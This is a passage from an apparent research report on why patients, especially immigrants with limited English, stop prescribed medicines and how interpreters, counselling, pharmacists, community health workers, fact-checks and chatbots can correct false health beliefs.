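Clinicians who listen without judgment can still give an opinion. In Medical Economics, Price says that doctors trying to be even-handed sometimes fail to make a recommendation, although patients want the benefit of the doctor's experience. The doctor could accept that Lan was right about the cough and also advise her plainly to take losartan.

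### Professional interpreters

Interpreting errors by relatives and untrained staff are more likely to be dangerous than errors by professionals. Glenn Flores and colleagues recorded 57 emergency visits by Spanish-speaking families in Massachusetts and reported in 2012 that 12% of professional interpreters' errors could have harmed the patient. The share was 22% for untrained interpreters, 20% when nobody interpreted, and 2% for professionals with at least 100 hours of training. The families were not randomly assigned to interpreters, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

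In a randomised trial published in 2015, Casey Lion and colleagues compared professional interpreting by video and by telephone for Spanish-speaking parents in a children's emergency department. In the video group, 75% of parents could later name their child's diagnosis correctly, compared with 60% in the telephone group. Clinicians also went without an interpreter less often in the video group.

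A shared language may not be enough to improve adherence. Alicia Fernández and colleagues reported in 2017 that, among insured Californians newly prescribed a diabetes drug, 60% of Latino patients with limited English took too little of it, compared with 52% of English-speaking Latino patients and 38% of White patients. Those with limited English did no better if their doctor spoke fluent Spanish. An interpreter would let Lan explain why she stopped, but the doctor would still have to ask.

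### Teach-back, motivational interviewing and pharmacists

After agreeing on losartan, Lan's doctor could ask her to explain, through the interpreter, what she will take tomorrow and what she will do if the cough continues. Reza Negarandeh and colleagues tested this method, called teach-back, on people with type 2 diabetes and low health literacy in Iran. In their trial of 127 patients, published in 2013, those taught this way knew more and reported better adherence six weeks later than those who had usual care. Patients taught with pictures also improved, so the extra teaching may have mattered more than the method.

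Doctors rarely check understanding in this way. Dean Schillinger and colleagues recorded visits by patients with diabetes and low health literacy, and reported in 2003 that doctors checked patients' understanding of only 12% of the new ideas they introduced.

Teach-back tests whether a patient understands the instructions, but Lan could repeat them perfectly and still believe that losartan will destroy her kidneys. Motivational interviewing addresses that belief more directly. Instead of arguing, the clinician asks about the patient's own reasons for and against a change and builds on the reasons in favour. Lan might say that she fears dialysis but also wants to avoid a stroke like her mother's, and the doctor could ask how she weighs the two.

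In a 2008 study, Gbenga Ogedegbe and colleagues tested motivational interviewing with 190 African American patients who had high blood pressure. After a year of counselling sessions, adherence measured by electronic pill-bottle caps was 57%, against 43% with usual care. Systolic blood pressure fell six points more in the counselled group, although chance could explain that difference. Ana Palacio and colleagues pooled 17 trials in 2016 and found that patients who had motivational interviewing were 17% more likely to take their medicines as prescribed (95% confidence interval 5% to 31%).

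Pharmacists can speak to patients between appointments, which would have helped Lan, who stopped three weeks after starting. Under England's New Medicine Service, a pharmacist talks to the patient one to two weeks after a new prescription and again a few weeks later, asking about side effects, worries and missed doses. In a trial of 504 patients led by Rachel Elliott and published in 2016, 71% of those who had these conversations reported taking their medicine properly at ten weeks, compared with 61% of the others.

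Results for blood pressure itself are less certain. Barry Carter and colleagues added pharmacists to US clinics in a trial of 625 patients, more than half of them from minority groups. After nine months, 43% of the pharmacists' patients had their blood pressure under control, compared with 34% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Suen and colleagues also describe pharmacists' home visits to older people in Taiwan, after which patients took and stored their medicines better. The study was not a randomised trial, so something other than the visits may explain part of the improvement.

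None of these studies selected patients who had stopped a medicine because of a false claim. They show that the methods can help people who miss tablets for various reasons. Someone with a firm belief may be harder to persuade than someone who forgets. Community programmes may reach people who would not raise the subject with a doctor.

### The US rules on interpreters and machine translation

The clinic probably broke federal rules by relying on Lan's son to interpret. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bars discrimination in health care and covers virtually every organisation in the field, according to the National Health Law Program (2024). Under the regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a clinic that needs an interpreter to communicate with a patient must offer a qualified one free of charge (eCFR, text as of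 20 July 2026).

An adult relative may interpret during an emergency until a qualified interpreter arrives. Otherwise, the relative may interpret only if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present and the relative out of the room. The relative must also agree, the clinic must record the arrangement, and it must be appropriate in the circumstances. A child may interpret only temporarily in an emergency. Staff who speak some Vietnamese may interpret only if they are qualified. Patients may refuse language help, but a clinic may not require them to bring their own interpreter.

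According to a guidance letter from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), an interpreter must make clear the consequences of accepting or rejecting a proposed treatment. A patient's son who says only "She'll take it" does not meet that standard.

The regulation allows machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result when accuracy is essential, the text is critical to the patient's rights or access to care, or the language is complex or technical. Lan's new medicine plan would almost certainly need that review. A receptionist could probably use an app to tell her where to sit, but even an accurate app would not satisfy the duty to offer a qualified interpreter for the conversation about losartan. The rule does not cover a patient who uses a chatbot at home to translate a leaflet.

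The federal government has weakened its support for language access since it issued this regulation in 2024. After President Trump made English the official language, the Justice Department issued new guidance on language services in July 2025. NILC's *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access* (2025), a commentary by an immigrants' rights group, argues that the guidance leaves civil rights law in place. That narrow claim is correct, because guidance cannot repeal a law or a regulation.

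KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that ends the use of "disparate impact" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. A policy has a disparate impact when it unintentionally harms one group more than others, such as an English-only telephone line for refills. The rule could make it harder for HHS to act against such a policy under Title VI. It does not by itself remove the interpreter duties, which are in a separate regulation under Section 1557, but those duties help patients less if nobody enforces them.

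Many clinics were already falling short on language access. About half of adults with limited English report at least one language barrier in a health care setting, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026).

### Too little time, real side effects and clinicians' own mistakes

In the 2026 survey, 34% of doctors were not at all confident that they had enough time for sceptical patients. *How medical misinformation is changing the exam room* (2026), an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer, opens with a trainee who has five minutes left to finish examining a man in his early sixties. The lack of time is worse with an interpreter, because everything has to be said twice, so a 20-minute visit may contain little more than ten minutes of conversation.

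Longer visits alone might not change prescribing much. In a 2023 study of more than eight million US primary care visits, Hannah Neprash and colleagues found that each extra minute was associated with a fall of only 0.11 percentage points in the rate of unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions. Hispanic patients tended to have shorter visits than White patients. In a short visit, asking one good question about missed tablets and having a pharmacist call about the rest may work better than rebutting a video point by point.

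Hurried doctors may also dismiss a real side effect as something the patient read online. Beatrice Golomb and colleagues surveyed 650 people who believed statins had harmed them and reported in 2007 that their doctors more often denied than accepted a possible connection, even for symptoms with good evidence of a link to statins. The respondents were self-selected, and the SAMSON trial found that most symptoms on statins also appeared on placebo. But a doctor cannot tell from an average which patient has a real reaction. If Lan's doctor had blamed her cough on the video, he would have been wrong and given her more reason to trust the video than him.

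If a symptom is not dangerous, the doctor can often test whether a drug is causing it by stopping the drug for an agreed time, or switching it, and recording what happens. A cough caused by lisinopril, for example, usually clears within weeks of stopping the drug, though it sometimes takes longer. This test is unsuitable for drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly, including many epilepsy medicines and steroids.

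Patients may also distrust doctors because of poor care. Suen and colleagues cite a study of 200 older people in North Carolina in which Black patients averaged 6.2 medication-related problems and White patients 4.9, although the Black patients took fewer medicines. *When Patients Look Elsewhere*, a commentary in the state's medical journal, argues that misinformation takes hold where care is hard to reach or inconsistent. The commentary doesn't measure this, but its argument fits much of Lan's year. Her doctor relied on her son, asked a question that invited a yes, and raised the dose twice without finding out whether she had taken any of the tablets.

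## Which ways of correcting false medical beliefs work?

Corrections usually reduce belief in a false medical claim for at least a few weeks, but whether they change what people do is much less certain. The programmes that raised vaccination or screening mostly combined accurate information with practical help, such as reminders or directions to a clinic. Some chatbots have done this in China and Hong Kong, but in a trial in the United States, Canada and Britain a chatbot did no better than ordinary public health pages. Nobody appears to have tested whether correcting a false claim persuades immigrants to restart a medicine they had stopped.

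### Fact-checks

A good fact-check explains what is true as well as what is false. A mother whose son stopped talking soon after his MMR vaccination may find it hard to accept that the vaccine had nothing to do with it. Learning that signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children get the vaccine may help her, because it gives her another explanation for the timing.

Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They reported in 2021 that the fact-checks lowered false belief by about 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The effects of COVID-19 corrections may fade faster. In 2022 John Carey and colleagues found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs about the virus in the United States, Britain and Canada, but the improvement did not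 last. Neither study showed that fact-checks changed people's behavior.

Written fact-checks are of little use to people who cannot read well. In *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested a spoken alternative with 434 women recruited through literacy centres in India. They used AI to make two versions of a 12-minute Hindi video about ten false beliefs, including the claim that vaccines cause infertility. Both versions had the same script, but the presenter looked like a local woman in one and a Western woman in the other.

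On a scale from −1 to +1, the women's beliefs improved by 0.12 points with the local-looking presenter and 0.06 with the other, and the gains lasted three weeks. The local-looking presenter helped most with beliefs that the community reinforces, such as blaming women for infertility, and made little difference to beliefs about vaccines. The women answered an interviewer aloud, so some may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear.

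### Prebunking

Prebunking means warning people about a misleading technique before they meet it. For example, a short video might show how a seller uses one frightening story in place of evidence. A viewer may later recognise the trick in an advertisement for diabetes capsules.

Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran such videos as YouTube advertisements and surveyed roughly 22,600 users within about a day. They reported in 2022 that viewers identified the technique correctly about five percentage points more often than people who had not seen the videos. The videos were not about health, and identifying a technique in a quiz is easier than doubting a message from a relative. Rani and colleagues cite evidence that the effect lasts about a month, and note that nearly all research on these methods involves literate people online.

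Brief lessons have mostly had disappointing results in South Asia. An hour of media-literacy training had no effect in the Indian state of Bihar, but a four-month school curriculum on health misinformation worked better there. Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues tested the curriculum with 13,500 pupils in 583 villages. The pupils became better at telling true claims from false ones, and the improvement was still there four months later. Their parents improved too, which suggests that children can pass corrections on to adults whom a fact-checker would not reach.

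### Tip lines and messaging apps

A tip line lets someone forward a suspicious message from a private family chat to a fact-checker's WhatsApp number and receive an answer to share with the group. The correction reaches the chat only if a member doubts the message and is willing to contradict a relative.

The best trials have tested fact-checks sent to subscribers rather than replies to individual tips. In Zimbabwe, Jeremy Bowles and colleagues worked with a trusted civil-society group with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers, and varied when people received messages correcting claims about COVID-19. They reported in 2020 that knowledge rose by 0.26 standard deviations among the 864 people surveyed. The share who broke lockdown rules fell by an estimated 30 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise and comes from an indirect survey method.

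In a later trial in South Africa, Bowles and other colleagues sent people fact-checks every two weeks for six months. Recipients became better at recognising new false claims, and short texts worked better than podcasts. Neither trial concerned immigrants or prescribed medicines.

### Community health workers and ethnic media

A community health worker can ask a neighbour what worries her, answer in her language and help her make an appointment. Radio and newspapers in that language don't allow this kind of conversation, but they reach people who would never search for a fact-check.

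Jeremiah Mock and colleagues compared the two approaches in a trial of 1,005 Vietnamese American women in Santa Clara County, California. All the women could see or hear a Vietnamese-language media campaign about cervical screening, and half also met lay health workers. In 2007 the researchers reported that the share who had ever had a Pap test rose from 65.8% to 81.8% with the health workers and from 70.1% to 75.5% with the media campaign alone. The trial had no group without the campaign, so it gives better evidence for the health workers than for the media.

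Community health workers may also help people who already take medicines. In Miami, Olveen Carrasquillo and colleagues ran a trial with 300 Latino adults who had poorly controlled diabetes. After a year of home visits and telephone calls from the workers, average blood sugar (HbA1c) was about half a percentage point lower than with usual care. The workers also helped with other obstacles to care, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from correcting false beliefs.

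The strongest evidence for broadcasting comes from Burkina Faso, where Rachel Glennerster and colleagues randomly chose eight of 16 local radio stations to carry a family planning campaign for two and a half years. Use of modern contraception rose by 5.9 percentage points where the campaign ran. The campaign changed women's beliefs about contraception but not how many children they wanted, which suggests that better information caused the increase. Immigrants who can choose among hundreds of channels may hear a campaign much less often than listeners to a village station.

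### Dime La VerDAD

Dime La VerDAD ("Tell Me the Truth"), a Chicago programme, trains community health workers in Spanish-speaking neighbourhoods to use social media. In about 18 hours, the workers learn to check a source, design an infographic, tell a personal story and reply to people who disagree. They then post about vaccines and respiratory viruses on their own accounts.

Royan and colleagues plan to recruit at least 35 workers in seven neighbourhoods and divide them into four groups. In this stepped-wedge design, one group starts the training while the other three carry on as usual, and another group joins every six months until all four have started. The researchers can compare each group with itself before training, and with groups that are still waiting. The second comparison matters because a bad flu season may raise interest in vaccines everywhere. But the researchers do not assign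 the starting order at random, so the groups that start early could differ from those that start late.

The surveys will cover about 45 people from each worker's online network, or nearly 1,600 in all. The main outcome is whether those people are willing to get recommended vaccines or recommend them to others. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a rise from 45% to 68%, so they could miss a smaller but still useful improvement. They will also track vaccination rates in each area, but posts from only a few dozen people may not affect those rates.

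When the researchers published their plan in May 2026 they were still recruiting, and they have not yet reported results.

### Conversations with AI

Unlike a leaflet, which has to cover everybody's worries, a chatbot can focus on one person's. A father who fears that the HPV vaccine causes infertility can say so, get an answer about fertility, and ask for the evidence. *Generative AI and health misinformation* suggests that such an exchange may also make people less defensive than a one-way correction does.

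Interest in this method grew after an experiment in which Thomas Costello and colleagues asked 2,190 Americans to explain a conspiracy theory they believed, and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against their reasons. They reported in 2024 that belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when the AI had to persuade people without evidence. The facts also seem to matter more than who presents them, since in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations worked equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

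Vaccine trials have given less consistent results. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* found that GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intentions to vaccinate against HPV more than a CDC brochure did. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and they reported their intentions in the same session.

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents to talk with GPT-4o, read official health information or receive no message. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, who led the research, told Penn Engineering (2026), in *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." The conversation and the reading each lasted at least three minutes, and the chatbot was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating.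 The official pages immediately raised intentions to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no message, and the better of two chatbot versions raised them by 0.48. After 45 days, only the official pages still had a measurable effect, and it was small (0.17 standard deviations).

### Which chatbots changed behaviour?

None of the options in that trial increased reported vaccination, but three trials in Asia found an effect. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave parents in Shanghai and Anhui Province two weeks' access to a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on checked information (*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*). Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a WhatsApp chatbot that sent older Cantonese speakers videos suited to how ready they were to have the vaccine (*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*). It also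 answered questions from a prepared list.

The third trial is closest to this report's subject because it enrolled ethnic minorities. Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, recruited people from Pakistan, India and Nepal living in Hong Kong. About a fifth had no more than primary schooling. Participants used a simple chatbot with prewritten answers in English, Urdu and Nepali, and could have the text read aloud.

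| Trial | People analysed | Behaviour | With the chatbot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 2,671 parents | HPV vaccination received or booked within two weeks | 7.1% | 1.8%, usual care |
| Wang and colleagues | 374 people aged 65 and over | Pneumococcal vaccination by 12 months after the programme | 29.4% | 18.7%, standard videos |
| Wong and colleagues | 610 South Asian adults | Flu vaccination by three months after the programme | 68.0% | 2.0%, usual services |

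The result among older adults is the most convincing, because both groups received videos and everyone who reported a vaccination sent a receipt. About one extra person got vaccinated for every nine who used the full chatbot.

The Hong Kong trial among minorities probably overstates the effect. The researchers randomised only six community centres, three to each group, so a vaccination drive at one centre could have changed the result considerably. Only 2% of the comparison group got a flu vaccine, while the researchers had expected about 15%. The app also sent reminders and explained how to book. The same programme made no clear difference to COVID-19 vaccination.

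In China, most of the 7.1% had only booked an appointment, and just 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine, compared with one in the comparison group. Parents who used the chatbot got better at identifying rumours, but their willingness to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine did not rise more than in the comparison group. The chatbot may therefore have worked more by helping willing parents to act than by persuading reluctant ones. The researchers also sent the chatbot group a link every four days, which served as a reminder.

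Other trials have measured only attitudes or intentions. ScienceUpFirst's *Interventions to reduce vaccine hesitancy among adolescents* describes a French trial of nearly 9,000 pupils in which lessons or a chatbot improved attitudes to vaccination. One of the researchers behind a chatbot experiment in Kenya and Nigeria reports in the Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?* that the chatbot increased willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine, but that the team did not verify who got one.

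*Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the best summary for medicines taken every day. It combined six randomised trials and found a medium-sized improvement in adherence (0.69 standard deviations), but the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide. In the largest trial, researchers used pharmacy refills to follow 4,640 US patients who had been late collecting heart medicines. Patients who got chatbot messages had their medicine available on 63.0% of days, compared with 60.6% for usual care, a difference that chance could explain.

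A trial in Pakistan that measured adherence by counting pills found a much larger effect. Among people with high blood pressure, 83 of 220 in the chatbot group met the standard for good adherence, compared with 2 of 219 in the other group. But the chatbot group could also contact a doctor at any hour.

All of the chatbots in that review sent reminders, so the trials cannot show whether correcting a false belief improves adherence. A reminder would not have helped Lan, the invented patient who stopped her blood pressure tablets on purpose.

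### Do corrections backfire?

The worry that corrections make people more hostile comes partly from a trial of 1,759 US parents, which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported in 2014. Correcting the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism reduced belief in it, but also made the parents with the least favourable views of vaccines less likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. These parents may have thought of other objections to defend a decision they had already made.

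Later research suggests that such reactions are rare. Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found in 2019 that even people with a strong reason to resist did not become more convinced of the false claim. In the Kenyan and Nigerian experiment, the people who were initially most hesitant gained the most from the chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot's effect depended on parents' prior beliefs.

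A correction can do harm if it introduces a rumour to people who have never heard it. A clinic that texts every patient to deny an obscure claim about metformin may worry more people than it reassures. It would be safer to send the correction to groups where the claim is already common.

### Do AI tools make people rely on AI?

Rani and colleagues studied whether people learn to spot false claims by discussing them with a chatbot. For a month, 67 participants judged whether news items were real, with and without help from GPT-4o. They were about 21 percentage points more accurate with its help. But when they judged new items alone after the conversations, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week four than at the start.

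This decline is a reason for concern, but the study is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. The study had no group without AI, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline. Participants judged only four new items at each session, and the items were general news. They did better on their own afterwards if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, which suggests that developers could reduce any such effect.

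In the Chinese trial, 49.1% of parents with the chatbot asked a health professional about the HPV vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others, which is evidence against the worry that people will consult a chatbot instead of a professional. However, that chatbot had a narrow purpose and used checked information. *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure* warns that chatbots' conversational skill can also make false information persuasive.

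### Correct claims, change platforms or improve access?

Fact-checkers can act quickly when a specific claim is causing harm, but much of what discourages people from vaccinating is not false. For example, an accurate headline about a doctor who died after a vaccination contains nothing for them to correct. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) cites research in which vaccine-sceptical posts that were not factually wrong had 46 times the impact of posts flagged as misinformation, mainly because far more people saw them.

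This is an argument for changing how platforms recommend posts, but such changes are hard to test from outside a company. Removing posts has not always helped. David Broniatowski and colleagues reported in 2023 that overall engagement with anti-vaccine content on Facebook did not fall, even though the company took down many anti-vaccine pages and groups during the pandemic. Automatic detection could help moderators who work in languages other than English, but it needs training examples. Farid and colleagues had to translate an English collection of mental health videos to create the first expert-checked set in Bangla.

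Some of the strongest evidence for changing behaviour comes from improving access. Wong and colleagues cite a trial of 249,705 people in Argentina in which a WhatsApp chatbot more than tripled COVID-19 vaccine uptake by making the vaccine simpler to get, without trying to change anyone's mind. In villages in Rajasthan, India, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found in 2010 that reliable monthly vaccination camps raised the share of fully immunised children from 6% to 18%. Adding a small gift of lentils raised it to 39%.

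The best choice depends on why people are going without treatment. In the Chinese trial, almost three quarters of parents were already willing to vaccinate, but the vaccine was expensive and the preferred type was scarce. Suppose 75 of 100 parents are willing. Helping a fifth of them get an appointment would lead to 15 vaccinations. Persuading a fifth of the other 25 would produce only five more willing parents, who would face the same cost and shortage.

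Easier appointments alone would probably achieve much less among Somali parents in Minnesota, many of whom left their children unvaccinated because they feared that vaccination would cause autism. A health worker who speaks Somali could discuss that fear and book the visit in the same conversation. Such workers can also build trust over time, which a single fact-check cannot do, but a health department has to keep paying them between outbreaks.
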